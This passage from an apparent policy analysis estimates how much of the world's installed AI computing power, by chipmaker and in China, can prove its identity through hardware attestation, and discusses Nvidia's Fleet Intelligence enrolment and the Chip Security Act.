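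It is also unknown whether Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 can prove their identity through hardware-rooted attestation. In 2024, researchers at Huawei proposed Ascend-CC, a design for confidential computing on Ascend accelerators that wouldn't require the user to trust the host machine. The proposal shows that Huawei has worked on the problem, but not that the chips it has sold contain a device identity key or that customers can use the design.

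If the chips do have keys, Huawei and Cambricon would presumably certify them, as Nvidia does for its GPUs. A Chinese cloud company could then use Huawei's certificates to check a supplier or a data center it rents. A foreign inspector would have less reason to trust them, because the maker and the operator would answer to the same government. Huawei could certify a key held in software and present it as belonging to an accelerator.

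An inspector could reduce this risk by issuing a second certificate for each chip's key in person, as in the supervised re-enrolment of older chips. A verifier that required both certificates would reject any key that Huawei alone had certified.

Even with the second certificate, Huawei could have kept copies of the private keys if it generated them outside the chips and loaded them at the factory. Anyone with a copy could answer challenges after the real chip had moved. A chip that generates its own key and never releases it would avoid this problem, provided the inspector could verify that part of the design. The same concern applies to any maker that loads keys at the factory, including Nvidia, but it is more serious when the inspector has reason to doubt the maker.

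### Microsoft, Meta and Intel

**Microsoft Maia.** Microsoft designs Maia for its own data centers, so its position is similar to Google's. Maia's results on the four tests are unknown. Microsoft understands attestation from its work with confidential A100 and H100 virtual machines, but that doesn't show that Maia supports it.

**Meta MTIA.** It is also unknown whether MTIA chips can prove their identity through hardware-rooted attestation. Meta uses these chips for its own services, so it has no cloud customers who might ask it to publish certificates or verification software. Even if each chip has a key, Meta may be the only company able to check it.

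**Intel Gaudi.** Intel's open-source Linux driver provides some evidence that Gaudi can attest. It includes a command that asks the accelerator for a report on its boot. The requester supplies a random number, and the response includes measurements, a signature and a certificate. These are the main parts of the H100 procedure, so at least some Gaudi chips very likely have a signing key. The driver doesn't show whether the key is permanently fixed in the silicon, or whether Intel publishes what an outsider would need to check the report, so it is unknown whether outsiders can verify these chips.

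### Caliptra: a shared design for the root of trust

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that a chipmaker can build into a processor, an accelerator or another large chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs. Without it, each maker designs its own root of trust, which outsiders often can't examine.

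Caliptra standardizes an on-chip measured boot and chain of keys much like those Nvidia designed for the H100. The H100's fuses hold the device identity key itself, while Caliptra derives that key from a secret held in fuses. Caliptra's advantage is that several makers can use the same circuitry and boot code, which anyone can review. A reviewer would still need evidence that a finished chip contains the published design.

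Caliptra can prove a chip's identity to either its owner or an outsider. The maker certifies the identity the chip has when it leaves the factory. The owner can later add random data to create a second identity, which protects the owner if somebody copied the original secret during manufacture. The owner can certify this second identity for its own checks, but an outsider would still need the maker's certificate.

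A chip with a properly provisioned Caliptra block would pass the key test but might not pass the outside check. For example, Google could put Caliptra in every TPU and still be the only company able to check them.

A company's support for Caliptra doesn't show which of its products contain it. The first complete version of the design appeared in 2024, so it can't be in Nvidia's A100 or H100, Google's TPU v5e or v5p, or AMD's MI300X, which all launched earlier. Later chips might contain it, but a roadmap or an announcement of support isn't enough evidence for a pass. In its November 2025 account of TPU attestation, Google credits Titan and doesn't mention Caliptra. The table below therefore gives no accelerator credit for Caliptra.

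### Results by maker

In the table, "undocumented" means that the maker describes related security features but not this one. "Unknown" makes no claim about what the maker has published. Neither means that the chip can't support the feature. The second column names the component that the maker's documented attestation relies on, which may not be the accelerator.

| Chip | Source of documented attestation | Key | Outside check | Ordinary operation | Full CC |
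|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5p and earlier | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Not offered to customers |
| Google TPU v6e, v7 | Titan chip | Undocumented | Planned as of November 2025, for software only | Undocumented | Not offered to customers |
| Google TPU 8tx | Undocumented | Undocumented | Not yet released | Not yet released | Announced |
| Amazon Trainium, Inferentia | Nitro Hypervisor | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
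| AMD Instinct MI300, MI350, MI400 series | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft Maia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta MTIA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Intel Gaudi | The accelerator | Likely | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

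## Calculating the share

About 65 percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 is in chips whose identity an outsider can verify. If the check has to work without confidential-computing (CC) mode, the share falls to about 42 percent. Both figures count a chip as failing unless documentation shows that it passes, so the true shares could be higher. The calculation combines the installed-base table with the test results for each maker.

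### The formula and its inputs

For each test, the share is the computing power that passes divided by all the computing power:

share = Σ (units × H100e per chip × fraction passing) ÷ Σ (units × H100e per chip)

Σ means a sum over every chip model in the table. Leaving out "H100e per chip" in both places gives the share of chips instead of the share of computing power.

The chip counts run to December 31, 2025, but the test results reflect what chipmakers had released by late 2026. A Blackwell GPU sold in 2025 therefore passes the ordinary-operation test, even though Nvidia did not make its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service generally available until May 2026.

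The fraction passing is usually 0 or 1. A documented or inferred "yes" gives 1 and a "no" gives 0. Where the result is unknown or undocumented, the low case uses 0 and the high case uses 1. Three results need a further decision:

- Google planned to let outside experts inspect evidence from its TPU servers, but only about their software. The calculation treats the outside check for the TPU v6e and v7 as undocumented.
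- Google does not let customers run confidential computing on any TPU in the installed base, so TPUs fail the full-CC test in both cases.
- It is unknown whether Grace-Blackwell racks support full CC, and Nvidia doesn't publish how many Blackwell GPUs it ships in them. Epoch AI describes the 72-GPU rack as the "overwhelmingly popular" form of Blackwell. The calculation assumes that racks hold 80 percent of Blackwell GPUs and HGX servers hold the rest.

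Nvidia's B300 shows how one row works. Nvidia had sold about 1.50 million of them, each worth 2.53 H100e:

1.50 million × 2.53 ≈ 3.79 million H100e

The table totals 20.46 million H100e, so the B300 supplies 18.5 percent of the computing power. It passes the key, outside-check and ordinary-operation tests wherever it is installed, so it adds 18.5 percentage points to each of those shares. For full CC, the low case includes only the fifth of B300s assumed to be in HGX servers, which add 3.7 points, while the high case includes all B300s, which add 18.5.

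The table below groups chips by maker or generation and applies the same rules to every chip. "0–1" means 0 in the low case and 1 in the high case.

| Group | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Key | Outside check | Ordinary operation | Full CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 5.93 | 4.65 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, HGX servers | 0.68 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
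| Nvidia Blackwell, Grace racks | 2.74 | 6.91 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Google TPU | 6.02 | 3.78 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Amazon Trainium, Inferentia | 2.15 | 1.08 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.89 | 1.24 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Huawei, Cambricon | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| **Total** | **20.82** | **20.46** | | | | |

### Results for the four tests

| Test | Low case (millions H100e) | High case (millions H100e) | Share of computing power | Share of chips |
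|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 13.3 | 20.5 | 65–100% | 45–100% |
| Outside check | 13.3 | 20.1 | 65–98% | 45–95% |
| Ordinary operation | 8.6 | 15.5 | 42–76% | 16–67% |
| Full CC | 6.4 | 16.4 | 31–80% | 32–66% |

The key test and the outside-check test have the same low case because the same chips pass both. Every chip credited with a key is an Nvidia Hopper or Blackwell GPU, and Nvidia has released what outsiders need to check those two generations.

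The low and high cases are not equally likely, and their relative likelihood depends on the test. A maker can put a key in a chip without telling anyone, so the true share of computing power with keys could be well above 65 percent. But outsiders can't check a chip until its maker gives them certificates and reference values. If Google or Amazon had released these for their accelerators, their customer documentation would very probably describe them. The lack of such documentation is therefore evidence that the chips fail the outside check.

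That argument is weaker for AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, which may have published relevant details that the "unknown" ratings don't reflect. If all of their chips passed, the outside-check share would be 75 percent. A reasonable estimate is therefore 65 percent, with some chance that it is higher, up to about 75 percent. The high case of 98 percent would require Google and Amazon to have released tools that neither company describes.

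Counting chips instead of computing power gives lower shares for the first three tests because many of the undocumented chips have little computing power each. Google's TPU v5e makes up 11 percent of chips but only 2 percent of computing power. An inspector planning site visits could expect only about one accelerator in six to have documented support for attestation in ordinary operation.

The full-CC figures also assume that every Hopper and HGX Blackwell GPU is in a server with a suitable processor, but some are not. According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia had sold about 1.04 million H100s and H800s by the end of 2023, when the oldest Intel processor on Nvidia's support list had just launched. If all of those GPUs are in older Intel servers that can't run CC, the full-CC share falls by 5 percentage points. It would fall further if buyers kept choosing older processors after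 2023.

Errors in the sales estimates matter less than these questions of capability. If the other rows are correct, moving every Hopper and Blackwell row from the bottom of its range to the top raises the low case for the outside check from 61 to 69 percent. The same calculation gives about 40 to 44 percent for ordinary operation.

### What moves the answer most

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the low case as it was.

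| Change | Test affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace-Blackwell racks support full CC | Full CC | 31% | 65% |
| Grace-Blackwell racks cannot attest | Outside check | 65% | 31% |
| Grace-Blackwell racks cannot attest | Ordinary operation | 42% | 8% |
| Hopper can attest without CC mode | Ordinary operation | 42% | 65% |
| Outsiders can verify all TPUs | Outside check | 65% | 83% |
| Makers missing from the table hold 10% of the world's computing power, all unable to attest | Outside check | 65% | 58% |
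| The count includes 740,000 early A100s | Outside check | 65% | 64% |

Grace-Blackwell racks have the largest effect, at 34 percentage points. Their rating for full CC is uncertain because Nvidia's own statements conflict. Their ratings for the outside check and ordinary operation are much less likely to change. Still, the racks' rating is inferred from other Blackwell GPUs, and more than half of the computing power credited with an outside check depends on it.

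The result also depends on the assumption that racks hold 80 percent of Blackwell GPUs. The low case for full CC rises from 31 to 40 percent if they hold 60 percent, and falls to 23 percent if they hold all of them.

If Nvidia can provide a firmware update that lets Hopper chips attest in ordinary operation, that update would raise the share more than any other software change to chips already known to have keys.

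The effect of the TPUs is smaller but also less certain, because it depends on how many there are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts their total at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, against 3.78 million in the table. Across that interval, making every TPU verifiable by outsiders would add 16 to 21 percentage points to the outside-check share. Even if no TPU can attest, a higher count would lower the share by making the denominator larger, so the low case would be 67 percent at 3.1 million H100e and 63 percent at 4.5 million.

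Epoch AI's downward revision of its Trainium2 count had a similar effect, raising the outside-check share by about 2 points although no chip's capability had changed.

Two other uncertainties affect the ordinary-operation share more than the outside-check share. If Nvidia's count of its shipments is right, the table has too few Blackwells and slightly too many Hoppers. Correcting both raises the ordinary-operation share from 42 to 46 percent and the outside-check share by about 1 point. But if new chips take three months to install, many of the Blackwells were not yet running at the end of 2025, and the ordinary-operation share of the computing power that was running falls to about 36 percent. The outside-check share would still be about 65 percent.

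### Old A100s are a small part of the gap

On the documented evidence, outsiders cannot verify chips supplying 7.17 million H100e, or 35 percent of the total. The A100 makes up little of that share, although discussions of chips that can't attest often focus on it.

| Chips without a documented outside check | H100e (millions) | Share of the gap by computing power | Share of the gap by number of chips |
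|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 3.78 | 53% | 52% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.24 | 17% | 8% |
| Amazon Trainium, Inferentia | 1.08 | 15% | 19% |
| Huawei, Cambricon | 0.75 | 10% | 12% |
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 0.32 | 4% | 9% |

The custom chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers account for about 15 times as much of the missing computing power as Nvidia's A100 and A800. Adding the 740,000 A100s that Nvidia probably sold before the count begins doesn't change the comparison much. Even if none had been retired, the older Nvidia GPUs would then make up less than 8 percent of the missing computing power and 14 percent of the missing chips.

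This matters for policy because the A100 problem will go away as owners replace old hardware. Yet removing every A100 and A800 from the count would raise the outside-check share by only 1 percentage point. The custom chips are much newer, and Google is still buying more of them. The A100 is known to fail, but whether the custom chips pass is undocumented, so Google or Amazon might be able to close part of the gap by publishing certificates and verification tools for existing hardware.

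### Nvidia alone

The shares are much higher for Nvidia's GPUs, which have few undocumented results.

| Test | Share of Nvidia's computing power | Share of Nvidia's GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 98–100% | 90–100% |
| Outside check | 98% | 90% |
| Ordinary operation | 63% | 33% |
| Full CC | 47–98% | 64–90% |

It is therefore defensible to say that nearly all of Nvidia's AI computing power can attest if operators switch on CC mode. This is not true in ordinary operation, because Nvidia's 5.9 million Hopper GPUs, which need CC mode to attest, outnumber its 3.4 million Blackwells.

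In the low case, the share for full confidential computing (CC) is higher by number of GPUs than by computing power, the reverse of the usual pattern, because the low case counts Hopper GPUs but not the more powerful Blackwell GPUs in Grace racks.

### Chips inside China

The calculation for China starts with chips that Chinese buyers acquired legally or that Chinese companies designed. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so their worldwide sales are a good estimate of the number in China. The calculation also assigns all Ascend and Cambricon chips to China.

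Chinese companies could also buy ordinary A100s until the US restrictions of October 2022. Nobody has published a count of those sales. Nvidia had probably sold about 1.33 million A100s worldwide by then, including the early ones missing from the installed-base table. China accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales while the company was selling the A800 and H800 there. If China's earlier share was similar, it received about 250,000 A100s.

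China probably had no legally exported H200s at the end of 2025, because the US government decided to allow them only that December. Smuggling is a much larger unknown. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by then, with a median of 660,000.

| Chips in China, end of 2025 | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, bought before the restrictions | 0.25 | 0.08 | No |
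| A800 | 0.12 | 0.04 | No |
| H800 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Yes |
| H20 | 1.50 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 0.71 | Unknown |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Unknown |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Unknown | 0.66 | Yes (assumed) |
| **Total** | | **1.87** | |

Without the smuggled chips, the total is 1.21 million H100e, which fits another Epoch AI finding. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a quarter of the computing power China acquired legally or made itself. A quarter of 1.21 million is about 300,000.

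The calculation assumes that the smuggled chips are Hopper or newer. Online listings provide some evidence for this. The US security think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Some smuggled chips are probably A100s, which predate Hopper. If A100s make up a tenth of the smuggled computing power, the outside-check share given below falls by about 4 percentage points at the median.

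| | Low smuggling estimate | Median | High smuggling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips (millions H100e) | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| All chips in China (millions H100e) | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| Outside check, Chinese-designed chips fail | 42% | 53% | 69% |
| Outside check, Chinese-designed chips pass | 92% | 94% | 96% |

China's share rises with the amount of smuggling because smuggled chips are modern Nvidia GPUs. Among chips that China acquired legally or made itself, only 28 percent of the computing power has a documented outside check. Almost two-thirds of that 28 percent comes from the H20, which has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power. H20s make up 44 percent of all legally acquired and domestic chips by number, which is more than their share of the computing power.

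The figures don't measure whether owners would cooperate. An operator with smuggled GPUs has an obvious reason not to answer an attestation challenge, so even if a high share of China's AI computing power is capable of attestation, that may be of little practical use.

None of the legally acquired Nvidia chips can attest in ordinary operation, so the documented share that can depends on the smuggled chips. At the median smuggling estimate, it ranges from zero if they are all Hopper to 35 percent if they are all Blackwell. Epoch AI's total isn't enough to narrow that range. For full CC, the corresponding range is 18 to 53 percent, and the share is as low as 18 percent only if all the smuggled chips are in Grace-Blackwell racks that don't support CC.

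Uncertainty about Huawei's production has a smaller effect. Using the ends of the production ranges for its two chips moves the median outside-check share from 53 percent to between 48 and 58 percent.

### How the share has changed

Hopper first shipped in late 2022, and within a year chips with a documented key supplied most of the world's AI computing power. The table below shows this change, reconstructed from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates with the later correction for Trainium2. It includes an allowance for early A100s, which mattered much more when the stock was small.

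| End of year | Hopper's share of Nvidia's computing power | Share of the world's computing power with a documented key | Blackwell's share of the world's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8% | 7% | 0% |
| 2023 | 65% | 58% | 0% |
| 2024 | 78% | 63% | 7% |
| 2025 | 34% | 64% | 42% |

The first two rows are less reliable because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024. They also describe the hardware rather than what outsiders could check at the time, because Nvidia's tools for checking an H100 reached general release only in 2024.

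In the same reconstruction, the stock grows from 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, before the allowance for early A100s, to 20.5 million a year later. This matches Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which reports that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Hopper supplied about 77 percent of the computing power in Nvidia's AI chips, which is consistent with the 78 percent for the end of 2024. Hopper's share then fell quickly as Nvidia switched production to Blackwell, which overtook Hopper in cumulative computing power in the third quarter of 2025.

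*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that Hopper would supply 35 percent of the combined computing power of Hopper and Blackwell at the end of 2025. Without the A100 and A800, the installed-base table also gives 35 percent.

The two estimates agree partly by luck. IFP counts 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s, compared with 4.43 million in the table. It counts 3.1 million Blackwells instead of 3.42 million, and assigns each one about 2.27 H100e instead of 2.53. These differences lower the numerator and denominator of the ratio by similar proportions. The estimates also aren't independent, since IFP took its Hopper count through 2023 from Epoch AI.

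IFP's counts are more useful for testing the global result. Replacing the table's Hopper and Blackwell rows with them gives 60 percent for the outside check and 39 percent for ordinary operation, both only a few points below the main estimates.

The share of computing power with a documented key hardly changed in 2025, although the installed stock tripled, because Nvidia's part of the market stayed close to two-thirds and Blackwell mostly replaced Hopper, which already had keys. The share able to attest in ordinary operation grew much faster because it depends on whether a chip is Hopper or Blackwell.

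In the fourth quarter of 2025, the latest with data detailed enough to break down by chip, Blackwell supplied about 65 percent of the AI computing power sold and Hopper supplied less than 1 percent. Nearly every new chip that passed the outside check therefore also passed the ordinary-operation test, and the two shares should converge as Hopper becomes a smaller part of the stock.

### A projection to the end of 2027

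The projection below makes four assumptions:

- The computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.
- Nvidia supplies 60, 65 or 70 percent of it, and all of Nvidia's new GPUs are Blackwell or Rubin.
- No other maker's chips pass.
- Chips retire at an even rate between three and six years after sale.

| Nvidia's share of new computing power | Outside check, end of 2026 | Ordinary operation, end of 2026 | Outside check, end of 2027 | Ordinary operation, end of 2027 |
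|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 54% | 61% | 58% |
| 65% | 65% | 57% | 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 68% | 60% | 69% | 67% |

Most of the world's AI computing power would be able to attest in ordinary operation by the end of 2026 under any of these market shares, without a new law or any change to existing chips. Retirements contribute less than 1 percentage point, because chips sold before 2025 are a small part of the projected stock.

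The second assumption isn't quite right, because Nvidia still sells some Hoppers in China. It sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, which would be roughly 90,000 H200s at about $27,000 each. The projection implies worldwide sales of about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, so the error is around 1 percent of new computing power.

Nvidia's share might fall, mainly because of Google. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 22 percent of the projected total for that quarter. That is almost the same fraction as in late 2025, but TPU shipments had doubled in one quarter. If Google gave outsiders the means to verify the TPUs it buys in 2027, and these again supplied 22 percent of new computing power, the share of installed computing power that outsiders could verify would be about 14 percentage points higher at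 the end of that year.

China's share may fall while the ordinary-operation share elsewhere rises. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia sells the roughly 21 million H100e implied by the middle row of the projection, Huawei would produce less than about 0.86 million. Adding the full 0.86 million would lower China's documented outside-check share from 53 to 37 percent. Legal H200 imports and further smuggling would offset some of the fall.

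### Published claims and the tests they fit

Several published figures look like estimates of how widely the necessary hardware is already in use, but they answer different questions.

Epoch AI says that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. That figure is close to the outside-check share because almost all of Nvidia's computing power passes the outside check. It doesn't measure the share for ordinary operation, because it includes Hopper, or the share for the key test, because other makers' chips may also have keys.

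In December 2025, IFP reported that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, primarily used Hopper chips. This supports the claim that the largest known clusters could pass an outside check if their operators switched on CC mode. It also means most of those clusters consisted mainly of GPUs that Nvidia's monitoring service can't attest.

The tests can give very different shares for the same fleet. According to IFP, Colossus, the AI company xAI's group of data centers in Memphis, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 GPUs in June 2025. All of them have keys that outsiders can check, assuming that GB200s attest like other Blackwells. Under the test for ordinary operation, only the GB200s count, and they make up 13 percent of the GPUs and about 28 percent of the computing power.

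Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100e, of which almost 4 million are TPUs. At most about a quarter of Google's computing power therefore has a documented outside check, compared with all of Colossus. A global share of 65 percent would poorly predict how much an inspector could verify at either company.

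## How many capable chips actually attest

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, covers over 100,000 GPUs, probably less than 1 percent of the Hopper and newer GPUs that Nvidia has sold. Some of the enrolled GPUs are Hoppers, which the service monitors but can't attest. Other GPUs attest to customers who use confidential computing (CC), but no company has published how many.

The table separates what Nvidia's GPUs could do at the end of November 2026 from what operators had set them up to do. It leaves out other makers because none has documented a way for outsiders to check its accelerators.

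| | GPUs | Share of capable GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Can attest in some mode | About 17 million | 100% |
| Can attest in ordinary operation | About 11 million | About 65% |
| Running in CC mode | No public total | Unknown |
| Enrolled in Fleet Intelligence | Over 100,000 | About 0.6% |
| Attested by Fleet Intelligence | Fewer than the number enrolled | Below about 0.6% |

### Enrolled in Fleet Intelligence

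Nvidia said in a press release on November 30, 2026, that enrolment covered "over 100,000 datacenter GPUs in the field." Its most recent shipment count, which ran through October 2025, was 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Enrolment equals about 1.4 percent of those 7 million GPUs.

That percentage is too high for late 2026, because by then Nvidia had shipped GPUs for another 13 months. If Nvidia supplied 65 percent of new computing power, as in the middle row of the projection, it sold about 19 million H100e between January and November 2026, equivalent to 7.5 million Blackwells. Adding the 9.35 million Hoppers and Blackwells in the installed-base table gives about 17 million GPUs, and 100,000 is 0.6 percent of that. The actual total is probably somewhat lower, since some of the new GPUs are Rubins, which are more powerful.

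Enrolled GPUs make up an even smaller share of the world's AI computing power. The same projection puts the world total at about 50 million H100e. The 100,000 enrolled GPUs would supply 0.2 percent of that if they were all H100s, or 0.5 percent if they were all B200s.

The true number is probably not much larger than the "over 100,000" Nvidia reported. Nvidia published the figure the day before its chief executive began answering questions in Congress about smuggling, so it had good reason to give the highest round number it could. Even 200,000 GPUs would be only 1.2 percent. The figure could also be too high. If Nvidia counted each Blackwell die as a GPU, as it did in its 2025 shipment figures, the service might cover as few as 50,000 Blackwell packages.

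It is also unclear whether the figure includes Nvidia's own GPUs. When the service became generally available in May 2026, Nvidia wrote that it drew on experience running "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in DGX Cloud, its cloud service. That is probably more than Fleet Intelligence covers, so either Nvidia has not enrolled most of that fleet or the words "in the field" exclude it. Enrolling it could double or triple the published figure without making any other company's chips easier to check.

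Nvidia has not broken the 100,000 enrolled GPUs down by generation or said how many pass attestation. If the enrolled GPUs had the same mix of generations as all those sold, about 65,000 would be Blackwells or Rubins. The true number could be very different, because early users may have enrolled only their newest clusters, or only old ones that needed closer monitoring. Fleet Intelligence's software can't attest a GPU in CC mode, so the GPUs it attests don't overlap with those running in CC mode, and the two totals could be added if both were known.

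Nvidia also does not automatically receive GPU location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Jacobs argues in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service is unlikely to do much against smuggling as long as it is optional, because operators can decline to join. Low enrollment also keeps inspectors from treating a missing GPU as suspicious, since more than 99 percent of capable GPUs are missing from the service, nearly all for innocent reasons. A GPU's absence is informative only if it belongs to a group whose members all have to enroll.

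### Running in confidential-computing mode

The largest known use of Nvidia's confidential computing may be Apple's. Nvidia says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing as it expands to Google Cloud. Nvidia mentions the scale of this adoption but doesn't give the number of GPUs. Corvex's production deployment and Microsoft's confidential virtual machines on Azure also show that companies use the feature for real work, but these examples can't be added up to a total.

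Cloud providers' catalogs can show which GPU types customers may rent in CC mode and in which regions, but not how many servers in each region offer it. That number may also change from day to day, because operators can switch CC mode on and off.

For a rough sense of scale, if racks hold 80 percent of Blackwell GPUs, as assumed for the global estimate, about 8 million Nvidia GPUs belonged to product groups with documented support for full CC by November 2026. One percent of them would be 80,000 GPUs, or 10,000 eight-GPU servers. Apple might need that many for a service that answers requests from phones around the world, but a smaller cloud company probably would not.

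The share of capable chips that attest is unlikely to be large, because CC mode is poorly suited to big training clusters. Most of the largest publicly known clusters in 2025 consisted mainly of Hopper chips, which can attest only in that mode. The poor fit gave their operators a technical reason to leave it off, and as far as is known, they had no legal reason to use it. So the sites with the most capable chips are probably among those where the fewest chips attest.

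Surveys of confidential computing adoption can give a very different impression because they count companies rather than chips. A bank that protects one database on an Intel processor counts as an adopter even if it owns no GPUs. Some surveys also include pilots and plans. Most firms could therefore report adopting the technology while almost no AI accelerators run in CC mode.

Even an accurate count of the chips that attest would include some whose results an inspector doesn't see. In confidential computing, the customer usually verifies the GPU's attestation report, so the result doesn't go to a regulator. To use these GPUs' attestations as evidence, an inspector would have to obtain the reports and the customer's challenges, or send its own challenges.

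### Nvidia's conditions for cloud providers

Two conditions set by Nvidia and one bill in Congress could raise the number of GPUs that attest, but only some of these would apply to chips that are already installed.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Chips already installed | GPUs it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's condition for Southeast Asian partners | Reported as a requirement for new partners | Possibly | Unknown, and largely included in the next row |
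| Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds outside the US | Announced, with no start date | Probably | Hundreds of thousands, perhaps over a million |
| Chip Security Act | Approved for the final defense bill, not yet law | Only when they move or change hands | From none to about 2 million a year |

The first condition applies in Southeast Asia, where computing providers must join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Tom's Hardware report citing Bloomberg. The status brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia has not said whether existing partners must enroll to keep it, and providers that don't want the status don't have to join.

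A new US rule has since made the offer of preferred access less attractive to local companies. From November 19, 2026, exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The condition may therefore add few GPUs beyond those Nvidia's broader requirement would add.

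That broader requirement, which Nvidia announced on November 30, covers "non-US Neocloud providers." Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, unlike the general-purpose clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia's wording suggests that all neoclouds outside the United States will have to comply, whereas CBS News and The Standard say the requirement applies to some providers. It is also unclear whether "non-US" refers to a company's headquarters or to the location of its data centers. A European company with GPUs in Texas might be covered if the term refers to headquarters, but not if it refers to data centers.

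Nvidia does not limit the requirement to new purchases, and an operator can install the software on a server that is already running. The requirement could therefore apply to Hoppers and Blackwells bought years ago, but not to A100s, which the service doesn't support.

Enforcement is less certain. According to TecnoAndroid (2026), Nvidia has given neither a timetable nor an exact method for verifying locations during audits. Nvidia's strongest leverage is probably future supply, since a neocloud that refuses to enroll may not get the next generation of GPUs. This gives Nvidia little hold over a company that has stopped expanding or can no longer import new chips.

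Nvidia has also not said how many GPUs these companies own. The table below shows what different numbers would mean, using the estimate of 17 million capable GPUs. It assumes that every covered provider enrolls its whole fleet, and that Blackwells and Rubins make up 65 percent of those fleets, the same proportion as worldwide.

| Share of capable GPUs held by covered neoclouds | GPUs enrolled | GPUs that could attest through the service | Share of world AI computing power attested |
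|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 340,000 | 220,000 | 1% |
| 5% | 850,000 | 550,000 | 3% |
| 10% | 1.7 million | 1.1 million | 6% |

The lowest row in the table is more than three times today's enrolment. The highest row still leaves about nine-tenths of capable GPUs outside the service, because most of the biggest owners are American companies and many are not neoclouds.

The number of chips that attest would also depend on which GPU generations each fleet contains. A neocloud that owned only H100s would add none unless Nvidia extended the feature to Hopper.

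Commerce's November rule restricts exports to data centers that give companies headquartered in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of remote computing power (roughly 760 H100s). According to Holland & Knight, exporters must find out how the data center screens its customers. Attestation doesn't show who is renting a GPU, so the rule gives operators little direct reason to turn it on.

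### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make chip tracking a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). It is now part of the negotiations over the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Eastland's unnamed sources say the measure changed little in the negotiations, so earlier drafts are a reasonable guide to its contents.

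A June draft from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips. The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to a GPU already running in a Malaysian data center until the owner moved it abroad or passed it to someone else.

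The bill would not necessarily make any chip attest. The committee's March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as a security mechanism. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, reads the text as letting Commerce choose among several such options, and the quoted wording supports this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" as another option. This probably means statements by a company, not signatures from a chip, because an earlier draft from the House Rules Committee refers to periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States.

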